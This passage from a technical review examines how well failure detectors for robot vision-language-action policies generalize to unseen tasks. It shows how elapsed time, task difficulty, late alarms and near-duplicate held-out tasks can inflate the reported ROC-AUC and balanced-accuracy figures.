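VLABench, a simulated benchmark with tasks such as selecting a playing card or putting a flower in a vase, is harder. Park and colleagues ran π0.5 on seven seen and three unseen VLABench tasks, and the policy succeeded in 40.3% of rollouts. Hide-and-Seek drops from 85.6% on seen tasks to 71.3% on unseen ones, and SAFE-MLP drops from 78.8% to 64.1%. Hide-and-Seek's training method adds about seven points on both seen and unseen tasks but does not narrow the gap between them. The detector's lead over the simplest methods also shrinks on unseen tasks, where the nearest-neighbor score reaches 70.4%. But the nearest-neighbor method reaches only 53.5% on seen tasks, and scoring 17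 points higher on tasks it has no data from is a sign of how noisy these figures are.

On a physical xArm 6 robot, Hide-and-Seek performs far better than any detector in the Franka test. Park and colleagues used two families of four tasks, one with colored cubes and one with kitchen objects, and held out one task from each family. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 25 demonstrations of every task.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | Cube, seen | Cube, unseen | Kitchen, seen | Kitchen, unseen |
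|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | 96.6 | 91.4 | 96.8 | 97.2 |
| SAFE-MLP | 99.2 | 79.7 | 78.4 | 87.8 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 72.3 | 71.4 | 84.6 | 59.5 |
| logpZO | 69.9 | 66.0 | 89.5 | 83.7 |

These figures are based on few failures. An unseen task has 40 rollouts, of which about 15 fail, so each missed failure lowers balanced accuracy by about three points in that draw. SAFE-MLP loses 19.5 points on the cube tasks and gains 9.4 on the kitchen tasks, which is hard to explain except by chance or by one task being much easier than another. The tasks within a family are also similar. Putting the green cube into a container is not entirely new to a detector trained on the yellow one, and this probably accounts for much of the difference from the Franka result.

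Ma and colleagues made the LIBERO-10 test harder by training FailureSpot, their probe that uses a small number of human step labels, on three tasks and testing it on the other seven. The training set has 90 rollouts and the test set has 350. π0 fails in about 19% of its attempts, so only about 17 of its training rollouts are failures. The main comparison uses ROC-AUC to measure how well the scores rank whole rollouts and single steps.

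On whole rollouts from unseen tasks, the MLP version of FailureSpot scores 81.8 with π0 and 82.6 with π0-FAST, which is 4.4 and 8.2 points lower than on seen tasks. The best competitor with π0 is ActProbe, a detector by Huang and colleagues that uses only the policy's output actions, at 69.5. With π0-FAST, logpZO is close behind FailureSpot at 81.1. A few well-chosen step labels thus appear to help a good deal with π0, even with so few training tasks. When Ma and colleagues trained the same MLP on step labels alone, without the action-based targets or the selection of uncertain rollouts, it scored 58.6 with π0, so the labels help only in combination with the rest of the method.

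No method works well with OpenVLA. The MLP version of FailureSpot scores 50.3 on unseen tasks and 50.6 on seen ones, and the best method on unseen tasks, ActProbe, reaches 58.5. Ma and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA's single-step actions weaken their signal because there are no overlapping plans to compare. That may explain FailureSpot's result, but not why SAFE-MLP, which doesn't use overlapping plans, scores only 54.5 on the same unseen tasks.

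Ranking single steps gives higher numbers. The MLP version of FailureSpot reaches 90.5 on unseen tasks with π0 and 63.0 with OpenVLA. A detector does well on this measure if it scores steps after the mistake higher than normal steps, which it can do by recognizing attempts that have already gone wrong.

### Scores that learn only from successes

A different kind of probe predicts how much of the task remains. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, trained one on successful demonstrations, labeling each step with the fraction of the demonstration still to come, 1 − t/T, where t is the current step and T the last one. The probe is a linear function of the policy's features. During a rollout, the failure score is

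s_t = (predicted fraction remaining) − (1 − t/μ),

where μ is the average length of a successful attempt. If successful attempts take 20 seconds and the robot is 15 seconds in, a quarter of the task should remain. If the probe's output is 0.60, the score is 0.35, which means that the robot is well behind schedule.

The progress probe was tested with π0.5 on six VLABench tasks, with 100 rollouts per task, half of them failures. The detectors were trained on three tasks and tested on the other three, and the scores were averaged over all 20 ways of choosing the training tasks, so they don't depend on one particular choice. On unseen tasks, the progress probe has a ROC-AUC of 90.0, SAFE-MLP 89.6 and SAFE-LSTM 85.9. With all six tasks in the training set, the figures are 90.9, 93.0 and 92.3. In that setting, with a threshold that flags 5% of the successes, the progress probe catches 64% of failures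 by the end of the rollout and SAFE-MLP catches 77%.

The same comparison supports the argument against using novelty alone as a sign of failure. Three novelty scores trained only on successes have ROC-AUCs between 87 and 90 when all six tasks are in the training set, but between 63 and 67 on unseen tasks. Progress probes, also trained only on successes, lose about one point. Being behind schedule seems to indicate failure about as well on new tasks as on old ones, unlike being unfamiliar.

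The progress score needs an expected duration. A truly new task has no successful attempts to take it from, so someone would have to estimate it.

On a physical Franka arm, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 20 rollouts on each of six tasks and scored individual steps. On unseen tasks, the progress probe averages 81, against 69 for logpZO and 60 for SAFE-MLP. For a progress probe trained on all six tasks, they report an average of 78, but their scores for the six tasks average 72. That average is low mainly because of one task, pouring coffee beans into a bowl, on which the probe scores 26 when the task is in the training set and 84 when it is not. Transfer would not explain that difference, and 20 rollouts are too few to identify the cause. On the other five tasks, the probe averages 81 with the task in training and 80 without.

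In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, the same group (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) also tested a progress probe on corrupted camera images. They used the same 20 divisions of six VLABench tasks, but their positive examples are rollouts in which they blurred, discolored or partly covered the images, or added noise to them, from some point onward. On whole rollouts from unseen tasks, SAFE-MLP scores 91.7 and the progress probe 85.1. These scores measure how well a method detects corrupted images, and a rollout with slightly blurred images might still succeed, so they do not belong in a comparison of failure detectors.

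However, the output of that study's basic probe barely changed when the researchers replaced the target object in the instruction, for example asking for an apple instead of a pear. The probe evidently estimated progress from the images alone. Such a probe would probably give a low failure score to a robot that smoothly picks up the wrong object, a common kind of failure on LIBERO-X.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports its main LIBERO-10 results without separating seen from unseen tasks, so these results don't show whether its detector transfers to the unseen ones.

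### How much detectors lose on unseen tasks

The table below gives the figures for each study's proposed detector, using the MLP versions of SAFE and FailureSpot. The gap is the seen-task figure minus the unseen-task figure, so a positive gap means the detector did worse on unseen tasks. The last column gives the gap for SAFE-MLP in the same test.

| Study and test | Measure | Seen | Unseen | Gap | SAFE-MLP gap |
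|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*: OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | ROC-AUC, rollouts | 72.7 | 73.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | ROC-AUC, rollouts | 90.1 | 80.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | ROC-AUC, rollouts | 73.5 | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | ROC-AUC, rollouts | 89.5 | 84.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| π0-FAST, physical Franka | ROC-AUC, rollouts | 86.8 | 64.2 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| Park and colleagues: OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | Balanced accuracy | 85.2 | 83.4 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
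| π0, LIBERO-10 | Balanced accuracy | 88.5 | 89.2 | −0.7 | 6.9 |
| π0.5, VLABench | Balanced accuracy | 85.6 | 71.3 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| π0.5, physical xArm, cubes | Balanced accuracy | 96.6 | 91.4 | 5.2 | 19.5 |
| π0.5, physical xArm, kitchen | Balanced accuracy | 96.8 | 97.2 | −0.4 | −9.4 |
| Ma and colleagues: π0, LIBERO-10 | ROC-AUC, rollouts | 86.2 | 81.8 | 4.4 | 10.7 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | ROC-AUC, rollouts | 90.8 | 82.6 | 8.2 | −1.2 |
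| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | ROC-AUC, rollouts | 50.6 | 50.3 | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues: π0.5, VLABench | ROC-AUC, rollouts | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| π0.5, physical Franka | ROC-AUC, steps | 72.0 | 80.7 | −8.7 | −2.0 |

In the results from Bhardwaj and colleagues, "seen" means the detector was trained on all six tasks, and the Franka figures are averages of the six task scores. The table leaves out Podolinsky and colleagues, whose main measure counts only failures that the detector flags before they begin.

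A small drop from seen to unseen tasks is a good result only if the seen-task score is high. FailureSpot loses only 0.3 points with OpenVLA because it was already no better than chance at separating failures from successes on seen tasks.

The figures in different measures can't be ranked against each other. Ranking steps is a different problem from ranking rollouts, and a detector can be good at one and poor at the other. Balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC differ in a more subtle way, because balanced accuracy depends on a particular threshold. On a plot of the true-positive rate against the false-alarm rate, one constant threshold is a single point. Draw straight lines from that point to the corners where the curve starts and ends, and the area under them is

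(true-positive rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2,

which is the balanced accuracy. The full curve usually lies above those lines, so the same detector usually has a higher ROC-AUC than balanced accuracy. In the invented example of ten rollouts, they were 83 and 79. A balanced accuracy of 80% is therefore normally a stronger result than a ROC-AUC of 80.

A gap in balanced accuracy can come from scores that rank failures and successes less well or from a misplaced threshold. With π0 on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, Park and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 89.2% for Hide-and-Seek with a threshold that varies over the rollout and 70.7% with a constant threshold of 0.5. The 14.3-point gap on VLABench could have either cause.

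### Why SAFE's figures differ between studies

Most later studies use SAFE as a baseline, and each trains its own copy. The copies' results on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, given below, differ a lot.

| Detector and policy | *SAFE*, ROC-AUC | Ma and colleagues, ROC-AUC | Park and colleagues, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP, OpenVLA | 73.5 | 54.5 | 77.5 |
| SAFE-MLP, π0 | 73.3 | 67.7 | 80.1 |
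| SAFE-MLP, π0-FAST | 80.4 | 69.5 | not tested |
| SAFE-LSTM, OpenVLA | 72.5 | 57.2 | 68.6 |
| SAFE-LSTM, π0 | 71.1 | 63.2 | 60.9 |
| SAFE-LSTM, π0-FAST | 84.5 | 73.4 | not tested |

The scores Ma and colleagues report are about 12 points lower on average than the original ones, and the difference is largest with OpenVLA. They trained the probe on three tasks instead of seven, with less than half as many rollouts, so lower scores on unseen tasks are expected. But their reimplementation also does much worse on the tasks it was trained on. With π0-FAST, SAFE-MLP scores 68.3 on seen tasks in their test and 90.1 in the original. The smaller training set may explain this too, or the implementations may differ. A test that changed only the number of seen tasks would show which.

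Park and colleagues used the same seven-three task split as Gu and colleagues' original study, but their SAFE-MLP looks better. They report a balanced accuracy of 80.1% with π0, which would normally go with a ROC-AUC above 80, while Gu and colleagues measured 73.3. The difference may come from how each study treats rollout length, because SAFE-MLP's score is a running sum. SAFE-LSTM's score doesn't accumulate, and in Park and colleagues' results it trails SAFE-MLP by 9 points with OpenVLA and 19 with π0. In the original study, the two are within about two points of each other on both policies.

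The VLABench results differ even more. With π0.5, SAFE-MLP has a balanced accuracy of 64.1% on unseen tasks in Park and colleagues' test and a ROC-AUC of 89.6 in Bhardwaj and colleagues' test. The two tests use different measures and different tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues kept only the six tasks on which the policy succeeds reasonably often, and balanced successes and failures within each. The gap could also arise if the detector ranks well but has a badly placed threshold.

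A new method's lead over SAFE depends on which version of SAFE it is compared with. With π0-FAST, FailureSpot scores 9 points higher on unseen tasks than the better of the two SAFE versions in its own study. But the original SAFE-LSTM, which was trained on more than twice as many tasks, scored 2 points higher than FailureSpot.

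## Elapsed time, task difficulty and late alarms as sources of inflated scores

A detector can reach a high ROC-AUC without picking up any sign that the current attempt is going wrong. Failed rollouts tend to last longer, come from harder tasks and end in a visibly wrong state, so a score that tracks any of these will rank failures above successes. Most published tests rule out only one or two of these explanations.

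### Elapsed time

The LIBERO simulator ends a rollout as soon as the robot completes the task, while a failed rollout runs to the time limit. Failures are therefore the longest rollouts, and a detector that only counted steps would separate them from successes perfectly.

Elapsed time is especially likely to inflate SAFE-MLP's results because its score is a running sum. Suppose its network has learned nothing and outputs 0.1 at every step of every rollout. If successes at a task take 200 to 300 steps and failures run to a limit of 500, the successes finish with scores of 20 to 30 and every failure finishes with 50, which gives a ROC-AUC of 100.

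*SAFE* describes this problem, and to correct for it, Gu and colleagues score all of a task's rollouts only up to the length of the shortest one. In the example, they would read every score at step 200, where all of them equal 20, and the ROC-AUC would fall to 50. However, the shortest rollout is normally the policy's fastest success, so one quick success shortens the window for all 50 rollouts. The detector then cannot catch a later failure, such as the robot dropping a pot at step 350.

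Gu and colleagues state this cut only for their table of simulated ROC-AUCs. They mention no cut for the LIBERO results that depend on a threshold, such as balanced accuracy and average detection time. SimplerEnv and the physical Franka arm don't need it, because every rollout of a task lasts the same number of steps whatever the outcome. A time-varying threshold gives some protection because it can rise with the scores of successful rollouts, but only while some of those rollouts are still running. If it then stays at its last value, a running sum that keeps growing will cross it in any rollout that lasts long enough.

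The main text of Hide-and-Seek, the detector by Park and colleagues, does not describe cutting rollouts short either, and both of its training losses compare rollouts at their full lengths. On LIBERO, a step counter that outputs 0 until the slowest success has ended and 1 from then on could bring both losses to zero. Every failed rollout would peak at 1 and every successful one at 0, and within each failed rollout the scores after the jump would exceed those before it by the full margin. The trained detector evidently does more than count steps, since its alarms come near the failure onsets that a separate model marked on the videos, and a step counter would fire much later. Elapsed time may still contribute to its scores, and uncut rollouts could explain why Park and colleagues' copy of SAFE-MLP did better with π0 than the original.

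Scoring only the first part of each rollout can still let elapsed time inflate the results. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, studied monitors for software agents, which are language models that carry out multistep jobs on a computer, such as fixing bugs. One published monitor had a ROC-AUC of 63.0 when it received the first 25% of each run, but 56.6 when it received a fixed number of turns, chosen to give it about the same amount of input. A quarter of a long run is longer than a quarter of a short one, so the length of the excerpt reveals the length of the whole run, and that length alone scored 61.4. The first-quarter ROC-AUCs that Huang and colleagues use for ActProbe avoid this problem if the quarter refers to the task's time limit, but not if it refers to each rollout's own length.

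Comparing only steps from failed rollouts does not remove the effect of elapsed time. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle and trained a linear probe to identify the last steps before a failure. Among steps from failed rollouts, the probe reached a ROC-AUC of 97.2, while a score based on how much the policy's actions change under small image shifts reached 49.6. The failure time was the first moment when the software logged a wrong object, a drop or a stall, or the time limit if it logged none. In rollouts that ran out of time, counting steps would identify the target steps, because they always come last. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that their probe may be detecting progress through the task. They also trained and tested it on the same tasks and starting positions.

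Elapsed time is still evidence of failure, since an attempt that has taken twice as long as usual is probably failing. The progress probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues uses this explicitly by comparing the robot's progress with a schedule. But a timer gives an operator the same information, so a detector should have to outperform one. None of the 17 other scores in *SAFE* is a timer. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did run such a comparison, and three measures of how long a run had lasted so far beat a probe on the model's internal activations by 3 to 9 points of ROC-AUC at each of four early checkpoints.

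### Task difficulty

Suppose a policy attempts each of two tasks 100 times, succeeding 90 times at the easy one and 10 times at the hard one. A detector ignores what the robot does and gives every attempt at the easy task a score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task a score of 0.9. Across both tasks there are 100 failures and 100 successes, which makes 10,000 pairs of one failure and one success.

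| Failed rollout from | Successful rollout from | Pairs | Failure scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard task | easy task | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | always |
| hard task | hard task | 90 × 10 = 900 | tie |
| easy task | easy task | 10 × 90 = 900 | tie |
| easy task | hard task | 10 × 10 = 100 | never |

A tie counts as half, so the ROC-AUC is (8,100 + 900) / 10,000, or 90. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the ROC-AUC is 50. An operator could use the detector to identify the riskier task, but not to decide which attempts within a task to stop.

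Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues split the pooled figure into its two parts:

pooled = w × within-task + (1 − w) × across-task,

where w is the share of pairs in which both rollouts come from the same task. In the example w is 0.18 and the across-task ROC-AUC is 98.8. If every task has the same number of rollouts, w can't exceed one divided by the number of tasks, and it reaches that value only when all tasks fail equally often. In the common LIBERO-10 test, at least two thirds of the pairs behind an unseen-task figure therefore compare rollouts of different tasks. For the seven seen tasks the share is at least six sevenths.

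Task difficulty probably inflates scores more on seen tasks, because the detector was trained on outcomes from those same tasks and can learn how often each one fails. Gu and colleagues list success rates for SimplerEnv, where the policy succeeded on 77, 50, 80 and 40% of attempts at one robot's four tasks and on 44, 88, 79 and 43% at the other's. A detector that ranked attempts only by their task's success rate would have a ROC-AUC of 69 on the first robot's four tasks pooled and 73 on the second's. The seen-task results in SimplerEnv pool three tasks per robot, but the unseen-task results cover only one, on which such a detector would score exactly 50.

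A detector in that test could therefore rank attempts within a task equally well on seen and unseen tasks and still score lower on the unseen ones. This may account for part of the nearest-neighbor score's fall from 90.2 to 71.3. SAFE-MLP's 84.8 on the unseen SimplerEnv tasks is in effect a within-task result, which makes it more impressive than the similar figures from LIBERO-10.

Two other tests, the Franka test and Bhardwaj and colleagues' VLABench test, were designed to have as many failures as successes for every task, so a detector that only recognizes the task would score 50 on either. SAFE-MLP still scored 89.6 on unseen VLABench tasks, and task difficulty cannot explain that result.

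Pooling attempts from different tasks can also lower a score. If a detector ranks attempts well within each task but gives higher scores on one task than on another, successes at the first can outrank failures at the second. In the Franka result of 64.2 on unseen tasks, the ranking within each task could be better than the pooled score suggests. Scoring each task separately would show whether the detector fails to tell successes from failures or only lacks a common scale across tasks. If the scale is the only problem, a separate threshold for each task could fix it.

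Few within-task results exist. Neither *SAFE* nor Podolinsky and colleagues report any for LIBERO-10, and Park and colleagues also pool the tasks in their main tables. Apart from those on SimplerEnv, the closest results come from the physical-robot test by Podolinsky and colleagues, which holds out one task at a time, and the Franka test by Bhardwaj and colleagues, which scores the steps of each task separately.

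For software agents, scores fell sharply when runs were compared only with other runs of the same task. On about 80,000 runs of a bug-fixing agent, a score based only on how often the same model had failed at the same task reached a ROC-AUC of 94.5 pooled across tasks, but 50, which is chance level, within task. A monitor that followed the runs reached 68.6 pooled and 54.3 within task after five turns. Probes on the internal activations of two open models averaged about 51 within task over the first ten turns. A detector can also estimate the difficulty of a task it has not seen. A predictor that read only the bug report and the project name scored about 60 on held-out tasks before the agent had done anything.

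These numbers don't transfer directly to robots. The software benchmarks contain hundreds or thousands of tasks, so over 99.9% of the pairs compare different tasks, a far larger share than in a pool of three tasks. A robot's mistakes are also physical events, which may leave clearer traces in the policy's features than a wrong line of code leaves in a language model's. Attempts at the same robot task also start with the objects in different places, so a detector can raise even its within-task score by recognizing an awkward starting position.

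### Alarms at the first step

Gu and colleagues report that SAFE-MLP, with a target false-alarm rate of 15%, flags 40% of π0-FAST's failures on LIBERO after the first step. They present this as forecasting failures well in advance, and they could be right. π0-FAST typically fails through unstable motion, and a bad first plan may already be visible in the policy's features.

A detector that recognized hard tasks would give the same result. At the first step the robot has barely moved, and the features reflect mainly the instruction, the camera images and the starting pose. π0-FAST fails about 40% of the time on LIBERO-10, and its failures are unlikely to be spread evenly across tasks. If one of the three unseen tasks supplied 40% of the failures, a detector that flagged every attempt at that task would match the reported figure, but would also raise a false alarm on each of the task's successes.

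A simulator can restore a starting position exactly, so researchers could run the policy ten times from each one and check whether the first-step score is higher on the runs that fail. If it isn't, the score reflects the task and the starting position. That score would still help someone decide whether to let the robot try at all. Similarly, when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed computing budget, choosing tasks by estimated difficulty solved up to 3.5 times as many tasks as taking them in turn. Stopping unpromising runs early helped only when the monitor's within-task ROC-AUC reached about 84 to 93. That threshold is for saving computation, and weaker evidence could justify stopping a robot that might break something.

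### Late alarms and the failure onset

ROC-AUC is computed from the highest score in the scored part of each rollout, so a detector gets full credit even if its score rises only after the object has fallen. On LIBERO, cutting rollouts to the length of the shortest one limits this by removing most of the long aftermath. Nothing limits it on the Franka arm, where every rollout lasts a fixed 200 to 500 steps and the scored part includes the whole aftermath of each failure. Even so, SAFE-MLP did poorly on unseen tasks there. Fixed lengths also let a detector gain by recognizing a finished task. *SAFE* shows two successful Franka rollouts in which the running score stops rising once the robot is done, while in a failed rollout it can keep growing until time runs out.

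To judge whether an alarm came in time, researchers need to know when each failed rollout began to fail (the failure onset). Gu and colleagues had annotators watch the videos afterwards and mark the moment at which they would have taken over. The moment is easy to identify when the robot breaks something, but hard when it freezes and may recover, or when it keeps missing a grasp. In the hard cases, they marked a point a few seconds after the robot got stuck or after a few more tries. If an attempt looked sound but ran out of time, they marked its end. They did not label successful rollouts, though some may contain mistakes that the robot corrected. *SAFE* plots these onsets against the detector's alarm times but does not use them in its accuracy figures.

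Podolinsky and colleagues used Gemini to label failed rollouts, at a cost of about one cent each. Gemini first used the whole video to propose a type and time of failure, then used a slowed-down clip around that time to choose a single frame. The onset is the earliest point at which the mistake that caused the failure becomes visible. Where there is no clear mistake, they follow *SAFE* and use the moment when a person would take over, or the end of the rollout if the robot was only slow. A label placed at the first visible sign of trouble gives a detector less time to raise an early alarm than one placed a few seconds into a freeze, so "early" means slightly different things in the two studies.

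Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to mark when failures began, as a reference for their plots of accuracy against detection time. Their time-weighted accuracy penalizes late alarms based on when they occur in the rollout, not on how long after the onset they come. A prompt alarm on a failure that begins near the end therefore scores worse than a slow alarm on one that begins near the start.

### The early-detection area and its chance level

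Podolinsky and colleagues build the onset into the score itself. For each threshold they compute the usual false-alarm rate, FPR, and TPR_early, the share of failed rollouts with a first alarm at or before the onset. Plotting TPR_early against FPR for all thresholds gives a curve, and the early-detection area is the area under it up to a false-alarm rate of 40%, divided by 0.4 so that a perfect detector scores 100:

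area = (100 / 0.4) × ∫ TPR_early d(FPR), from FPR = 0 to 0.4.

They stop at 40% because a detector with more false alarms than that would be impractical to use.

The chance level on this scale is 20, not 50, for a score that is unrelated to failure and fixed from the first step. All its alarms come before any onset, and it flags equal shares of failures and successes, so TPR_early equals FPR at every threshold. The area under that diagonal up to an FPR of 0.4 is 0.4² / 2 = 0.08, and dividing by 0.4 gives 0.20. One of Podolinsky and colleagues' baselines, which measures the distance from a step's features to a few cluster centers, scores exactly 20.0 on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks with one of their two policies, with no variation between splits. A score that is the same for every rollout would produce that result.

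A useless score that changes during the rollout gets an area below 20, because it can raise a false alarm at any point in a successful rollout but can catch a failure only before the onset. If it spikes at random and the onset comes after half the length of a successful rollout, a false-alarm rate of x corresponds to an early-detection rate of 1 − √(1 − x), and the area is about 11. Several detectors in the study score between 8 and 20 on unseen tasks, which may mean only that their alarms are noisy or late. A step counter does not benefit from the many steps after the onset in failed rollouts, since those steps no longer count.

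This measure does not correct for task difficulty. In the example of the easy and the hard task, the score that only identifies the task flags 90% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 10%, always at the first step and therefore in time. Its early-detection area is 80 when the two tasks are pooled, but 20, which is chance level, within each task. VLA-TuG scores between 26 and 48 on unseen tasks, depending on the test. The 26 comes from the physical robot, the only test with a single unseen task at a time, where recognizing the harder task cannot help. That is 6 points above chance, though the results on the robot vary widely from task to task.

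Because the onsets are judgment calls, Podolinsky and colleagues recomputed the areas with every onset moved one and two seconds later, without retraining anything. Their two policies are π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia. The table gives the results on unseen tasks for their detector and two others.

| Test | Detector | Original onset | 1 s later | 2 s later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | VLA-TuG | 47.9 | 52.5 | 55.4 |
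| | SAFE-LSTM | 34.9 | 37.2 | 39.2 |
| | STAC | 36.4 | 43.0 | 53.2 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | VLA-TuG | 47.4 | 49.1 | 49.3 |
| | SAFE-LSTM | 51.2 | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| | STAC | 17.5 | 22.0 | 27.6 |
| Physical Kinova arm, GR00T | VLA-TuG | 25.8 | 26.3 | 26.5 |
| | SAFE-LSTM | 25.1 | 26.8 | 28.9 |

Every area in the table rises because a later onset lets more alarms count as early. On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, delaying the onset by two seconds adds 2.1 to 2.4 points for VLA-TuG and 3.5 to 4.0 for SAFE-LSTM, which does not change VLA-TuG's rank. On the physical arm, delaying it by one second puts SAFE-LSTM ahead.

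STAC, the score that compares successive plans, changes the most. With π0.5 it gains 17 points and ends up within three points of VLA-TuG. Many of its alarms evidently come in the two seconds after the labeled onset. Whether they are too late depends on the failure. An alarm two seconds after onset still leaves plenty of time to step in if the robot is stuck in front of a drawer, but not if it has just let go of a dish.

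## How new the held-out tasks are

In most of the studies, the held-out tasks were new to the detector but not to the policy, which had already trained on demonstrations of them. Some held-out tasks also closely resembled tasks in the detector's training set.

### Tasks the policy trained on

Gu and colleagues ran their LIBERO-10 tests with three policies already fine-tuned on LIBERO. Such policies normally train on demonstrations of 40 LIBERO tasks and then attempt the same 40 tasks in the same scenes (Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa, 2026, *MINERVA*). The 40 include the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, so all three policies had almost certainly trained on all ten, including the ones held out from the detector.

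Sendai and colleagues also measured how well a policy can do on LIBERO by memorizing. Their policy has 0.54 million parameters and no language encoder. Instead of an instruction, it receives one of 40 learned codes, one per task. It succeeded in 95.1% of 2,000 rollouts, 2.4 points below a reported result for π0.5, which is about 7,700 times larger. When they changed only which code stood for which task in a slightly larger version, its success rate fell from 96.75% to chance level. They conclude that an instruction on standard LIBERO mostly selects one of the memorized tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) supports this reading. Policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks dropped to 0% once the researchers altered the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings, and the policies kept making grasping motions when an irrelevant item had replaced the target.

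How new a task is affects which failures a detector is tested on. A policy that has memorized a task usually goes for the right object and then fumbles. Podolinsky and colleagues labeled the type of every failure in their rollouts. On LIBERO-10, the robot acted on the wrong object in none of π0.5's 110 failures and about three of GR00T's 169. On LIBERO-X, where GR00T succeeded in only 42% of rollouts, 37% of 1,258 failures involved the wrong object or control. A good result on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks is therefore little evidence that a detector can catch a robot that misunderstands a new instruction and smoothly does the wrong thing.

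Some users need a detector for tasks the policy has trained on but the detector has not. A factory, for example, might record demonstrations of each new job to train its policy but not want to collect dozens of failures to train the detector. The LIBERO-10 test is close to this situation, but its policy had trained on all ten tasks before anyone trained the detector. The factory would keep training its policy on new jobs after training the detector, which would change the policy's weights and perhaps the features the detector uses.

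For three of the studies, the table shows how the held-out tasks relate to the policy's training, how many ways the held-out tasks could be chosen, and how many of those the researchers tried.

| Test | Held out | Possible choices | Tried | Policy's training on the held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*: LIBERO-10 | 3 of 10 | 120 | 3 | almost certainly demonstrations of each |
| SimplerEnv | 1 of 4 per robot | 4 per robot | 3 | real-robot recordings of similar tasks |
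| Physical Franka | 3 of 13 | 286 | 5 | general DROID recordings only |
| Park and colleagues: LIBERO-10 | 3 of 10 | 120 | 3 | almost certainly demonstrations of each |
| VLABench | 3 of 10 | 120 | 3 | probably, since π0.5 trained on the benchmark's primary tasks |
| Physical xArm | 1 of 4 per family | 4 per family | 3 | 25 demonstrations of each |
| Podolinsky and colleagues: physical Kinova | 1 of 8 | 8 | 8 | 50 to 100 demonstrations of each |

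Only the SimplerEnv and Franka tests used policies that were not trained on demonstrations from the test setup. The SimplerEnv scenes copy the real recordings the policies trained on, so the tasks were still similar to ones the policies had seen. The Franka test comes closest to giving a robot an instruction its developers did not foresee, and SAFE-MLP's performance dropped most there. But the Franka tasks are also more varied than those in the other tests, so the results don't show how much of the drop comes from the policy's unfamiliarity with them.

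### Near-duplicates among the tasks

Three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks differ mainly in which two groceries the robot puts in a basket: alphabet soup and tomato sauce, cream cheese and butter, or alphabet soup and cream cheese. Two of these tasks take place in the same living-room scene.

There are 120 ways to hold out three of the ten tasks. Three of the ten involve the basket, so 35 of the 120 choices hold out no basket task and one holds out all three. In the other 84, the detector trains on one or two basket tasks and is tested on at least one other.

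Six more tasks form three looser pairs. Two involve putting moka pots on a stove, two involve putting mugs on plates, and two involve putting something inside a drawer or microwave and closing it. Only placing a book in a desk organizer has no obvious match. With this grouping, 62 of the 120 choices leave a similar task in the training set for every held-out task, and another 36 hold out the book task. Other people might group the tasks differently, since a mug and a moka pot need different grasps, but the basket tasks are clearly similar.

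Ma and colleagues ran a more demanding test in this respect, training on three tasks and testing on seven. Three training tasks can cover at most three of the five groups, so training always leaves out at least two kinds of task. In 35 of the 120 possible choices of training tasks, the detector trains on no basket task and is tested on all three.

The overlap is greatest on the xArm robot. Park and colleagues list four kitchen tasks:

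- Place the duck doll in the bowl.
- Place the carrot in the bowl.
- Place both the carrot and the duck in the bowl.
- Place the carrot in the bowl, then place the bowl on the plate.

Whichever kitchen task is held out, the detector still trains on a task with the same bowl and at least one of the same objects. If the held-out task is the carrot alone, two of the three training tasks include it. This overlap probably helps explain why Hide-and-Seek did as well on unseen kitchen tasks as on seen ones. The cube family has one distinct task, stacking the red cube on the blue one, while the other three all put cubes into a container.

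SimplerEnv has similar overlaps. In all four of one robot's tasks, it picks up an object and puts it somewhere else: a carrot on a plate, an eggplant in a basket, a spoon on a towel, and one cube on another. The other robot's tasks include opening a drawer, closing a drawer, and placing an apple in a closed drawer, so a detector tested on opening a drawer has already trained on a task that requires opening one. SAFE-MLP's high score on unseen SimplerEnv tasks is therefore good evidence that a probe can handle a new object or destination, but weaker evidence that it can handle a new kind of movement.

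The 13 Franka tasks overlap less. Eight move an object to a new place, including two that put a ball in a bowl and two that move a pot lid in opposite directions. Closing a door and closing a drawer are also similar. But pressing a button, unfolding a cloth and turning a cup upright have no close counterpart. Of the 286 ways to hold out three tasks, 166 include at least one of these three, so a random draw is more likely than not to test the detector on a movement missing from its training set.

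Success on near-duplicates is still useful. A household robot will often face the same job with a different mug, and a detector that needs no new failure examples for each mug saves a lot of work. But this is a smaller achievement than the word "unseen" suggests, and an average over random draws of held-out tasks mixes near-duplicates with harder cases in unknown proportions.

### Few of the possible splits are ever tried

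Each LIBERO-10 study that draws three random splits tries at most three of the 120 possible splits, or 2.5%. The chance that one of the three is the split that holds out every basket task is also 2.5%. A given task has a 70% chance of staying in the training set in any one draw, and so a 34% chance of staying there in all three. On average, three or four of the ten tasks are never held out.

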